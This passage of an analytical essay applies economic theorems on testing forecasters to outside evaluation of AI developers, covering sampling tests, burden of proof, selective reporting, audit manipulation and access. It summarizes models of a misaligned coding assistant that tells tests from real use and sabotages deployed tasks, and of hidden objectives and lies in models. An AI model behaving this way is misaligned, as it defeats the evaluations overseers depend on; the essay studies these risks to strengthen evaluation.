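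Cross-calibration does somewhat better, but a false expert can still pass if they know the other experts' strategies and none of those experts is informed. To stop two false experts from passing together, Feinberg and Stewart propose a stricter version in which the share of rainy days must fall strictly inside the announced interval. Two or more false experts then pass together only on a topologically small set of weather sequences.

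The stricter test can fail a true expert. If the chance of rain is always slightly below 10% but approaches 10% over time, the expert correctly announces "below 10%" every day, but the long-run share of rainy days is exactly 10%. The result also assumes that the experts choose their random forecasts independently. Two false experts who coordinate can make identical forecasts, and the test is then no better at exposing them than an ordinary calibration test is at exposing one.

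## Which premises hold for AI developers

Restricting what forecasters may claim removes one premise of the impossibility theorems, and adding a rival expert changes another. When an outside evaluator tests an AI developer's claims, some premises already fail because the evaluator is testing a product rather than the weather. No published paper seems to apply these theorems to AI developers, so this comparison is original analysis.

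Two papers address similar questions. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) calls on researchers to apply economists' results on monitoring, testing and delegation to AI. But the strategic party in its models is the AI system, not the company that sells it, and the work on testing that the paper cites, by Perez-Richet and Skreta, is not about forecasters. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) does study a company with private information that faces a regulator's test, but it doesn't use the forecaster theorems either.

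### Trials the evaluator can repeat

Someone who tests a weather forecaster sees only one sequence of days, but an evaluator of an AI system chooses the inputs, can submit the same input many times, and can often reset the system between trials. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a large pool and starts a fresh copy of the system for each one, no trial affects another, and each trial's chance of failure equals the system's failure rate over the pool.

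Random sampling lets an evaluator exclude some of the ignorant forecaster's best theories. Several of the lotteries in the impossibility proofs use theories that rule out certain strings of outcomes. Someone testing a weather forecaster can exclude such theories only by assuming they are false, but an evaluator who samples at random knows they are false because the sampling makes the trials independent. The developer can still say that the failure rate is uncertain, which would bring back the mixtures that protect a forecaster when the data are exchangeable. The evaluator can avoid this by asking only for an upper limit on the rate.

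Suppose a developer claims that a system gives dangerous advice on at most 1 task in 1,000. The evaluator runs 3,000 trials and accepts the claim only if there are no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

A system that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 has just under a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and a system that fails more often has a lower chance. Statisticians therefore say that zero failures in 3,000 such trials supports "at most 1 failure in 1,000" at 95% confidence.

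A developer who has no idea of the failure rate gains nothing by choosing its claim by lottery. Suppose the evaluator offers certificates for three limits: 1 in 100, after 299 trials without a failure; 1 in 1,000, after 2,995; and 1 in 10,000, after 29,956. For each limit, a false claim passes at most 5% of the time. A lottery only averages over the limits, so it can't raise the chance of passing with a false claim above 5%. The developer could improve its chance of passing by always choosing the loosest limit, but would then get only the least valuable certificate.

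The evaluator also has less reason than the forecaster's tester to care whether the party being tested is informed. A forecaster who passes without knowing anything gives the tester worthless forecasts. But a system that passes 3,000 trials probably meets the failure-rate limit, even if the developer never measured the rate.

### Failing some honest developers

A test that gives this protection also rejects many honest developers' claims. A developer who truthfully claims that a system fails 1 time in 1,000 will fail the test about 95% of the time. Under the same claim, a system that fails 1 time in 4,300 passes only about half the time. To pass 95% of the time, a system would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,500, far lower than the rate claimed.

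The test therefore does not accept the truth, and the impossibility theorems don't apply to it. Pomatto notes that economists and statisticians seldom insist on a test that accepts every possible truth, since most empirical studies assume a specific model from the start. Relaxing this requirement slightly can be enough to prevent manipulation by forecasters. *Mostly Calibrated* (Feinberg and Lambert, 2011) presents a calibration-based test that an ignorant forecaster cannot manipulate and that fails informed forecasters only under a topologically small set of true laws.

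A safety evaluator has a stronger reason to make this concession, because wrongly clearing a dangerous system may do much more harm than delaying a safe one. Pomatto allows a similar reading of his theory, in which the set of permitted claims is a standard that forecasts must meet to be useful. An evaluator who requires a comfortable safety margin sets such a standard, and honest developers close to the limit may not meet it.

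The theorems' premise of finite data holds for AI evaluators. In this example, though, having too few trials hurts honest developers near the limit and does not help ignorant ones. With 30,000 trials, the evaluator could allow up to 20 failures and still pass a system at the limit less than 5% of the time. A system that fails 1 time in 2,000 would then pass about 92% of the time, compared with 22% in the shorter test.

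### Who has to prove what

The 3,000-trial test makes the developer prove that the system is safe enough. An evaluator could instead presume that it is, and reject the claim only on strong evidence. With the same number of trials, the evaluator would then reject the claim after seven or more failures, because a system at the limit fails that often only about 3% of the time. This second rule therefore accepts a true claim with high probability. The table gives the chance of passing under each rule.

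| True failure rate | No failures allowed | Up to six failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | over 99% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 97% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | 61% |
| 1 in 200 | under 0.1% | under 1% |

Under the lenient rule, a system that fails twice as often as its developer claims will usually pass.

Some campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction oppose the current system of outside evaluations for a related reason. They argue that when experts disagree so widely about such a danger, companies should have to prove that their research is safe before continuing it. In their view, evaluations reverse the burden of proof, because companies carry on unless a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous. They also say that evaluators depend on the companies for access, and that evaluation work draws money and talent away from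 the campaign for binding rules.

Defenders of evaluations reply that the burden of proof already lies with the public wherever no law restricts AI. They also expect legislators to find it easier to demand proof of safety once evaluators have developed ways to provide it.

The critics are right that the burden of proof matters a great deal, as the table shows. Who bears it depends on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, not on the testing itself. If the company may release the system anyway, an inconclusive result has the same effect as a pass, even if the evaluator has announced the strict rule. A safety evaluator therefore benefits from dropping the theorems' main premise only if somebody is willing to hold back systems that may well be safe.

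Singh and colleagues discuss several proposals for placing the burden on developers. One is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets the regulator's standards. Another is a regulatory market, in which developers must buy compliance services. The reasoning behind these proposals is that developers know more about their models than regulators do, and so should bear the risk of having to demonstrate compliance. The mechanism Singh and colleagues propose follows this reasoning and starts from the hypothesis that the developer does not comply.

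### What developers may claim, and what they know

In the theorems, a forecaster can announce any probability law. AI developers have more freedom in one respect, since they can make claims that contain no probabilities, such as "graduate-level reasoning" or "very low risk".

Salaudeen and colleagues would take this freedom away by validating claims one at a time. Their first step is to decide whether a claim concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or an abstract quality, such as intelligence. The second is to state the claim explicitly, and the third is to review whether the evidence supports it. That review covers five kinds of validity:

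- Content validity: the test covers all the relevant cases.
- Criterion validity: its results agree with an established standard.
- Construct validity: it measures the intended quality and not, for example, skill at taking tests.
- External validity: the results carry over to other settings.
- Consequential validity: the review considers the real-world effects of using and interpreting the test.

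Salaudeen and colleagues want developers to explain, before deploying a system in a critical field such as healthcare, which claims their evaluations support and why. This approach restricts claims much as a paradigm restricts theories. Without it, the evaluator could not begin the 3,000-trial test, because there would be no definite limit to check. The approach also exposes the test's main weakness, external validity, since a failure rate measured on the evaluator's pool of tasks may not hold for the tasks that users bring.

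Another premise is that the claimant knows the test. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, surveys results in which an ignorant forecaster knows only the test. Concealing the test can help the tester somewhat. Olszewski and Sandroni give a two-day example in which the tester has to pass a true expert with a probability of only 3/8. An ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass with a probability close to 3/8. But for any lottery the forecaster uses, the tester could have chosen a test that the forecaster would pass with a probability of at most 2/8.

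In the AI example, a developer gains nothing from knowing that the evaluator will run 3,000 trials and allow no failures, but it would gain much more from knowing the tasks. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) examines fairness audits of companies that use automated decisions. A company that sees every query before answering any can adjust its answers as a group until they look fair. The auditor in the paper does have some background knowledge, a set of models that one could reasonably expect for the task. That set restricts which answers are believable, as a paradigm restricts which theories a forecaster may announce.

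### A claimant who supplies the data

Unlike a forecaster who has announced a 70% chance of rain, a developer can change the system being tested. A developer who expects a strict test may look for faults and repair them until the claim is true, which may be exactly what the evaluator wants.

But a developer can also tamper with the evidence. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) considers a developer who receives a query and returns the model's answer to a different one. The researchers trained 1,500 simple classifiers on artificial data, used about 1,050 of them to train a detector for such substitutions, and tested it on models it had not been trained on. The detector uses a single query and answer, and how much the answer contains depends on the auditor's level of access. The classifiers had only five input variables, so detecting substitutions in a large language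 model could be a very different problem. An evaluator who runs the model directly would not have to rely on the developer to pass on its answers.

A developer can also randomize the product instead of the claim. In the model of Singh and colleagues, a company pays a fee to enter a market and receives a license whose value depends on the test results. The regulator wants the license's expected value to exceed the fee for compliant companies but not for non-compliant ones. They prove that the regulator can achieve this only if the set of non-compliant result distributions is closed and convex. Convexity means that every mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

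Suppose a system may fail on at most 1% of medical questions and 1% of chemistry questions. Model A fails on 1.5% of the medical questions and none of the chemistry questions, and model B does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a service that sends each question to A or B by coin toss fails on only 0.75% of each kind, which complies. If the license depends on a single answer, the service's expected earnings are the average of what A and B would earn. A license that keeps both models from recovering the fee therefore keeps out the compliant service too.

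In the forecaster theorems, convexity helps the claimant because the tester must accept mixtures of honest theories. Here it helps the regulator by preventing a company from mixing two forbidden models into a permitted one. Unlike the regulator in this example, an evaluator who can collect thousands of answers can measure the medical and chemistry failure rates separately and so distinguish the mixed service from either model. Singh and colleagues also suggest replacing separate limits with a weighted average, although a good score in one subject could then make up for a bad one in another.

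The AI system may also respond to being tested. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with a coding assistant that may be misaligned, meaning it pursues undesirable goals. Before testing, a company puts the chance of misalignment at 50%. It runs 1,000 tests and, if it finds no sabotaged code, uses the assistant for 10,000 real tasks. If a misaligned assistant would sabotage 1% of all tasks whatever the circumstances, 1,000 clean tests would reduce the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

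A strategic assistant that can recognize the tests would behave well in all of them, so a clean record would not be evidence of anything. If it can't tell tests from real tasks, and gains only from sabotage after deployment, its best policy is to sabotage about 1 task in 1,000. It has about a 37% chance of passing, after which it would sabotage about ten real tasks. Testing would therefore catch most misaligned assistants and limit the damage from the rest.

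The most troubling case lies in between, when the assistant can only sometimes tell that it is in real use. Suppose that 1 real task in 100 contains an unmistakable sign of real use, and that no test does. The assistant's best strategy is then to behave well whenever it is unsure. It passes every test and then sabotages about 100 real tasks, and even a million tests would not catch it.

This undermines the 3,000-trial test more seriously than any lottery over claims. Random sampling shows how a system behaves on tasks from the evaluator's pool, but a strategic system may behave differently elsewhere. Kovařík and colleagues point out that success on a test shows that a system has an ability even if it recognizes the test, because it cannot succeed at something it is unable to do. But it can hide an ability, so tests offer much weaker support for a claim that a system cannot do something.

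Kovařík and colleagues argue that evaluations should allow for such behavior unless there is compelling evidence that a system is incapable of it. They see game theory as a way to find weak steps in a safety case, and warn against treating their simple models as descriptions of reality. The optimists they discuss expect that companies will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or that researchers will detect deception by studying a model's internal workings. The pessimists expect testing to fail for superintelligent systems and worry that improving it will create a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for the pessimists' view far from conclusive, and would answer the optimists by developing and trying out the proposed methods.

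### Developers who stay away

The economists' screening schemes work only if uninformed experts decline the test. Statisticians have studied a similar decision in drug approval. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes a framework in which a company pays to enter a trial and may know how well its drug works, while the regulator sees only the trial's results. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, point out that a lower standard of evidence encourages companies to run more trials of drugs that are unlikely to work. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, therefore model a regulator that considers how companies will respond when it sets the standard, and they check the model against data on drug approvals.

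Singh and colleagues express the basic problem in one inequality. A company with a bad product will enter if

α × R > C,

where α is the test's false-positive rate, R is the value of the market and C is the cost of entry. With a false-positive rate of 5%, entry is worthwhile if the market is worth more than 20 times the cost. The 3,000-trial test has the same weakness. A developer could submit 20 different systems that are all right at the limit and expect one of them to pass. A lottery over claims would not help this developer, but repeated attempts would, so the evaluator needs to count the attempts or charge for them.

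AI developers also lose less by declining a test than the company in the drug example does. A company that skips its trial can't sell the drug, but unless audits are compulsory, an AI developer can usually turn down an outside evaluation and release the system anyway. If good and bad systems can both reach the market untested, refusal doesn't separate them. Even a developer with a safe system may refuse because it wants to protect trade secrets or avoid delay.

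Voluntary participation also biases the overall results. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) notes that a regulator sees data only from companies that opt in, so the companies' choices about whether to opt in affect how often the regulator's verdicts are wrong. Similarly, a set of good evaluation results may come from developers who expected to do well, and would then be a poor guide to untested systems.

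### Harms that nobody can rehearse

The theorems apply best where an evaluator can't repeat the trial. Suppose a developer claims that the chance of its models causing a catastrophe is at most 1% a year. Supporting that claim at 95% confidence by observation alone would take 299 years without a catastrophe, assuming the risk stayed constant. If the true risk were 10% a year, there would still be a 90% chance that the first year passed without a catastrophe and the claim appeared to hold.

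A developer doesn't need a lottery to pass such a test, because a single year provides so little evidence. A lottery becomes useful if the developer makes many forecasts. For example, a developer might publish 1,000 probabilities, one after another, for events such as a new model helping to breach a company's network within a month. Each forecast would be settled before the next one appeared, and an evaluator would check whether the whole set was calibrated.

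The premises of Foster and Vohra's result on calibration then hold almost exactly. The developer may announce any probability, a developer who announced the true probabilities would pass the test, and nobody can rerun the events. A developer who knows nothing about the risks could choose forecasts at random and, by Hart's bound, keep the expected calibration error within 10 percentage points. This would be even easier for a developer who can influence the data. For example, a developer who has forecast a 20% chance that staff will discover a certain fault can also decide how hard they look for it.

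A similar difficulty arises with claims about how a model will behave under new conditions. Consider the theory that a model behaves well under all conditions and the theory that it behaves well only until it has worked unsupervised for a month. If no test lasts a month, every result the evaluator can obtain has the same probability under both theories. In Pomatto's terms, the distance between them is zero on the available data, so the evaluator can't distinguish them with any rule for scoring those results. The evaluator needs longer tests or other evidence, such as knowledge of how the model was trained, to rule out the second theory.

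When outcomes become known, comparing the developer's forecasts with another expert's may work better than testing the developer alone. An embedded evaluator could publish probabilities for the same events in advance. A calibrated but ignorant developer would then probably do worse than an evaluator who understood the risks. However, the evaluator would need to be well informed, and the developer holds much of the relevant information.

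## What the evaluator must know when the developer's information is hidden

A tester who writes a contract for experts can't see what an informed expert believes, what it would cost that expert to learn more, or what an ignorant expert believes. Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract attracts experts who can learn and deters those who can't. To write it, the tester doesn't need to know the informed expert's beliefs, only rough limits on the cost and value of learning. But the contract can fail if ignorant experts hold opinions that the tester doesn't know, and an AI developer who has never measured a risk probably still has an opinion about it.

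### The cost and value of learning

In the one-day weather example, with a reward of 280 and a fine of 600, every informed expert expects a profit, so the tester doesn't need to ask what any of them believes.

The tester needs an upper limit, T, on the cost of a useful signal, and a lower limit, ε, on how much the signal reduces the risk of the fine. Both limits must hold for every informed expert who is close to undecided. The fine must exceed T/ε, which is 20/(1/12) = 240 in the example.

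Suppose the tester underestimates the cost of the signal, which is really 60. With a fine of 600, the signal saves an undecided expert only 50 in expected fines, so the expert doesn't buy it and declines the contract. A tester who worries about this could raise the fine to 1,200 and the reward to 580. An undecided expert who buys the signal for 60 then expects 580 − 500 − 60 = 20, while an ignorant expert who tosses a coin expects 580 − 600 = −20. If the signal turns out to cost only 20, the contract still works, but the tester pays an undecided expert 80 on average after fines, when the original contract's 30 would have been enough.

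An AI evaluator can estimate the cost of running a test from the price of computing time, but it is much harder to estimate how much another month of internal testing would teach a developer about rare failures.

### Ignorant experts with opinions

The ignorant expert in this contract has no prior and considers only the worst case. In March 2023, Whitmeyer and Zhang also discussed an ignorant expert who can't learn but has a prior and maximizes expected payoff. They left this discussion out of the August 2025 version of their paper.

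If the tester knows the prior, they can still screen out ignorant experts. Suppose the ignorant expert puts the chance of rain at 40%. Under the original contract, this expert would rule out rain and expect a profit of 280 − 240 = 40. The tester can instead set the fine at 600 for wrongly ruling out rain and 400 for wrongly ruling out dry weather. Either choice now carries an expected fine of 240, so a reward of 235 is too low to attract the ignorant expert. Every informed expert still expects a small profit, after buying the signal if necessary.

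If the tester doesn't know the prior, no contract can attract every informed expert and deter every ignorant one:

1. Suppose the contract allows some statement that pays at least zero under some outcome. An ignorant expert who is certain of that outcome will accept the contract and make that statement.
2. To deter ignorant experts with every possible prior, the contract must therefore impose a loss for every statement under every outcome.
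3. An informed expert would then lose money too, whatever they had learned, and would also decline.

This applies to any finite menu of payments that depend on the outcome, so a more elaborate contract doesn't help. An ignorant expert also doesn't have to be certain whether it will rain to accept the original contract. Anyone who puts the chance of rain below about 47% or above about 53% will accept it.

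Whitmeyer and Zhang offer a weaker guarantee. If the informed expert can buy any amount of information short of certainty at a finite cost, then for any small share ξ, some contract attracts every informed expert and deters ignorant experts unless their priors fall within a share ξ of the possible priors. For example, with a reward of 1,000 and a fine of 100,000, an ignorant expert accepts only if they think the chance of rain is below 1% or above 99%. An informed expert who can pay 500 to predict tomorrow's weather with 99.9% reliability expects to gain 400, which is the 1,000 reward minus an expected fine of 100 and the 500 paid for information.

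This requires an expert who can predict the outcome itself almost perfectly. Nobody could do that if the true chance of rain were 1/3 or 2/3. A developer who has to predict a fixed system's score on a known test could come close by running the test first.

Whitmeyer and Zhang count priors by Lebesgue measure, which here is length on the scale from 0% to 100%. By that measure, 2% of priors would lead an expert to accept this contract. The share of ignorant experts who would accept it could be larger, because it depends on how their beliefs are distributed. Statisticians sometimes represent ignorance about a probability by the arcsine distribution, which puts more weight near 0% and 100%. If ignorant experts' beliefs followed it, about 13% of them would accept. If half of them were certain either way, at least half would accept.

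Such terms therefore won't keep out a developer who sincerely but wrongly believes its model is harmless. The evaluator needs evidence about the developer's judgment or about the model.

### One prediction at the right time

An evaluator can test a claimant's judgment by asking for a prediction and checking whether it comes true. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, model a client, such as a politician choosing an election analyst, who wants to hire only good forecasters. In each period, the forecaster privately receives a clue about which of two states of the world is true. A good forecaster's clues are right more often than a weaker forecaster's. A public event with two possible outcomes then occurs, and the client decides whether to hire. There are no fees or fines, and every forecaster wants the job.

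If the client could see the forecasters' clues, they would consider both accuracy and consistency. A good forecaster's clues tend to agree with one another. If chance strongly affected the outcome, the client might therefore even hire someone whose clues consistently pointed to the wrong one. But when forecasters report their own clues, consistency is not evidence of skill, because anyone can send the same report every time.

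Deb and colleagues prove that if the client doesn't hire by lottery, the best rule is to ask for one prediction at a well-chosen time and hire the forecaster if it comes true. If any series of reports guaranteed a job whatever the outcome, every forecaster would send it. The reports can therefore only determine which outcome gets the forecaster hired. The forecaster will choose the outcome that seems more likely, which amounts to making a single prediction.

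The timing matters because weaker forecasters eventually catch up. Suppose a good forecaster's clues are right 80% of the time, a weaker forecaster's clues are right 60% of the time, and the public outcome reveals the true state.

| Clues received before predicting | Good forecaster is right | Weaker forecaster is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 points |
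| 9 | 98% | 73% | 25 points |
| 101 | over 99% | 98% | 2 points |

The client does best to ask after five clues, but even then the screening is weak. If half of all applicants are good, about 58% of those hired will be. Deb and colleagues avoid the impossibility theorems partly by accepting this kind of imperfect screening. Their result covers much more general kinds of private information, as long as the public event has only two outcomes. It also doesn't require the client to commit to the rule in advance. A client who is willing to hire by lottery can do better if the forecaster receives clues for long enough.

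An evaluator could use the same approach to find out how well a developer understands its own system. Before the developer has had much chance to run similar tests, the evaluator could ask it whether the system will pass a certain test. After enough internal testing, even a careless developer could predict the result. Small errors in timing do little harm, according to Deb and colleagues, but the evaluator would still need to know roughly how much testing the developer had already done.

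### Results the developer chooses to show

Developers can also choose which test results to show. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) models a researcher who privately collects k results and shows an evaluator only the n highest. Each result is the product's true quality plus random noise, and the evaluator knows that the researcher is selecting.

Suppose the researcher collects ten results and shows only the highest. If the noise in each result is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest result is on average 1.54 above the true quality, with a standard deviation of 0.59. An evaluator who knows that the researcher collected ten results can subtract 1.54 and get a more precise measurement than one randomly chosen result would give.

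With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, the highest of ten results is often an extreme fluke. Selection then hurts the evaluator, because the highest result has a standard deviation of 1.24, compared with 1 for a random result. With Gumbel noise, selection neither helps nor hurts, because it only adds a constant of about 2.3, which the evaluator can subtract. In general, if the researcher shows a single result and F(x) is the probability that the noise is below x, selection helps when log(−log F(x)) is a concave function of x and hurts when it is convex.

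These comparisons are between one selected result and one random result. An evaluator who saw all ten results with normal noise could average them and reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 0.32. So even when selection helps, it doesn't justify hiding the other nine results.

The evaluator must also know k to make the correction. An evaluator who mistakes the best of ten results for a random one will overestimate quality by 1.54 on average. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about k tends to hurt the evaluator, although a selected result can still be more useful than a random one. Selection can even help an evaluator who is unaware of it but starts out strongly inclined to reject. The inflated results lead this evaluator to accept more products, both good and bad, and the gain from the good ones can exceed the loss from the bad ones.

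Real evaluators may not make the right correction. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment based on an earlier model by the same economists. Participants playing researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but those playing evaluators deviated from it significantly. The researchers always gained from the opportunity to manipulate.

For an AI developer, k might be the number of times it ran a benchmark, or the number of model versions it tried. If ten versions are equally good, one scores highest only by luck. If some are really better, choosing the best one is ordinary product development, and luck explains only part of its score. An evaluator can remove most of the luck by testing the chosen version again on new tasks. If it has to rely on the developer's results, it needs a record of all the runs, including those of discarded versions.

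### What developers know and evaluators do not

Evaluators seldom get such records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to internal evaluation results, source code and training data as "currently highly limited". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators often can't verify the information they do receive.

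*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists information that developers have reason to keep private, including the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture, the training methods, the safeguards and the exact version under test.

Without the training data, an evaluator may mistake memorization for ability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn by writing code for TikZ, a graphics package. This looks impressive to anyone who doesn't know that people have posted code for many such animal drawings online, and that the training data could have included it.

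Evaluators need to know whether the version they test is the one that will be released, because a developer could submit a cautious model for testing and release a more useful but less safe one. They also need a version without safeguards to find out the most the model can do. Comparing it with the protected version shows how much the safeguards achieve. Developers have reason to limit access to the unprotected version, since it could do harm if it leaked.

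A company may keep its records closed to outsiders even after a serious incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes the only outside investigation of the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because the law defines critical safety incidents too narrowly.

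The embedded evaluators who began work later in 2026 can see more, but there are few of them. Most outside evaluators still send inputs to a model and examine its outputs.

### Auditing a flexible model from outside

Research on fairness audits shows how little an outside evaluator can guarantee about a company that is willing to change its model. In a framework that Yan and Zhang proposed in 2022, called manipulation-proof auditing, an audit goes as follows:

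1. The company tells the auditor what type of model it uses, such as decision trees.
2. The auditor sends queries and records the answers.
3. The company may then switch to another model of the same type, as long as the new model gives the same answers to those queries.

The third step has this restriction because the auditor can repeat the queries later. The auditor wants to know the model's demographic parity gap, which is the share of one group that receives a favorable answer minus the share of another group that does. A good audit has a small "diameter", the difference between the highest and lowest gaps among all models consistent with the recorded answers.

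Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if the company's type of model can produce any pattern of answers, then

diameter = 2 − (s₁ + s₀),

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has queried. Suppose there are 1,000 possible loan applicants, 500 in each group, and the auditor queries 50 from each. The diameter is then 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8. Since the gap always lies between −1 and 1, the auditor has ruled out very little. Querying half of all applicants would still leave a diameter of 1.

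The formula depends only on how many members of each group the auditor queries, so no method of choosing queries can beat picking them at random. With such a flexible model, the auditor learns nothing about one applicant from the answer about another. Godinot and colleagues extend this conclusion to models that can fit any set of audit answers and still make few errors elsewhere, as many large models can.

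They also ran experiments on three datasets: students' exam results (395 records), repeat offending (6,172) and income (22,268). They used four families of models: linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small trees. Across 500 settings of these models, they simulated random audits of 10% of each dataset. The diameter was larger for more flexible types of model on all three datasets, and it came close to its maximum of 2 on the student and income data.

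The most accurate settings for the two larger datasets were usually not very flexible, so an honest company might well choose a model that is easy to audit. But in most cases, a dishonest company could switch from the most accurate setting to the one that was hardest to audit and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on the small student dataset.

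Despite the theorem, a random sample still gives a good estimate of how the current model behaves, and 3,000 trials without a failure still support a claim about the version the evaluator tested. But they guarantee nothing about a version the developer substitutes afterwards. A large language model can receive so many different inputs that any test covers a negligible share of them, so requiring the replacement to give the same answers on the test would hardly restrict it.

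An evaluator can deal with substitution without seeing inside the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the developer built it. They say cryptography might eventually prove that the tested and released versions are the same. The evaluator could also test the model on a new random sample after release. This would probably reveal a large change, as long as the developer couldn't tell the evaluator's queries from ordinary users'.

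A later paper, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), finds that a company can hide unfairness by changing a few targeted answers during the audit. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 people, 200 of them in the smaller group, and the groups' approval rates differ by 15 percentage points when the limit is 10. Each changed answer in the smaller group moves its approval rate by half a point, so the company can pass by changing ten answers, or 1% of the total. If the auditor already knew the correct answers to a random 50 of the 1,000 queries, the auditor would have only about a 40% chance of noticing any of the changes. The paper therefore proposes a protocol that keeps the company from tailoring its changes to the auditor's set of queries.

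An auditor's background knowledge helps only while it stays secret from the company being audited. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* shows that a company that knows which models the auditor would find believable can always present one that is both believable and fair, whatever model it uses in practice.

### What deeper access adds

Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access, which covers only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access covers the model's weights, architecture and activations (the internal values it computes while producing an answer). Gray-box access covers only some of these. Outside-the-box access, as *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it, covers material such as source code, training data and internal evaluation results.

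How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim and on how much the evaluator can trust the developer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* compares three tasks by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. In the first task, the probes estimated demographic parity gaps for 1,650 small classifiers that answered honestly. More queries and larger probes improved the estimates more than access to internals did. In another task, the probes had to detect whether a developer had substituted one answer for another, and access to internals was decisive.

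The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer, a stage of the model's internal processing, was crucial, and access to further layers mattered much less. For kinds of lies absent from the probes' training data, larger probes helped, but deeper access didn't always help.

These results are consistent with those of Godinot and colleagues. Outputs can be enough to measure an honest company's model, but they offer little protection against a company that manipulates the audit. However, the experiments may overstate the benefit of deeper access, because the researchers knew which answers were lies and could train the probes on labeled examples. An evaluator looking for an unknown kind of deception has no such labels.

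Researchers have also tested whether deeper access helps auditors who have no labels. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* cites a game in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model through the interface that customers use did not.

### Secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to refuse access. Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and anyone who copies the weights gets the model for free. Training data may include personal information that privacy law protects, and details of the safeguards could help attackers get around them. Other reasons are less respectable. Bucknall and colleagues note that secrecy about training data can shield a company from copyright claims.

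Publication raises a separate conflict. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

Evaluators have secrets too, such as private test items. Tests of whether a model could assist with cyberattacks may contain dangerous information. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can in principle record every query. Some developers offer not to keep customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise.

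Bucknall and colleagues describe a mutual privacy problem in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. A developer may not need to read the test items, but it wants assurance that evaluators are staying within the agreed limits, and monitoring the evaluators could reveal the items. Working inside the developer's systems protects the weights, which never leave the company, but it can make this conflict worse by letting the developer watch the evaluator's work.

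Technical solutions are at an early stage. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, have so far protected developers in this setting but not evaluators. In one demonstration, a secure area on a chip ran a private test on a private model, but the setup could run only benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Using a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' information would require no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

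Some people object that evaluators should not have much privacy, because nobody can tell whether their tests are any good without inspecting their methods. Bucknall and colleagues find this argument compelling but suggest that an accreditation body could check evaluators' quality without making their tests public. A second objection is that developers could help if they knew more about the tests. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behavior had it known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving evaluators more information about the model could achieve much of the same benefit and preserve more of their independence.

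Some of the most useful information would reveal little about how a developer built a model. A version identifier would help an evaluator detect substitution, and a count of internal test runs would help correct for selective reporting. For a fairness estimate, a developer who won't share the model's internals could offer more queries instead. The case for access to weights and training data is strongest when the developer claims that a model has no hidden objective, because the model's answers may give no sign of one.

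Developers can refuse all of this as long as evaluation is voluntary. A legal requirement would strengthen the evaluators' position, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted one could put the models' security at risk.

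## Tuning to the test, and whether secrecy prevents it

Evaluators often know too little about the models they test, and developers may know enough about a test to tune their models to it. Developers have submitted many versions of a model and published only the best score, and they can also gain a lot by training on material that resembles the test. Keeping the tasks secret reduces the gain from such training. But the tasks become less secret as the evaluator uses them, and secrecy doesn't stop a developer from picking the luckiest of several versions.

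### Submitting many versions

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let a few companies test several versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for vision. Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none.

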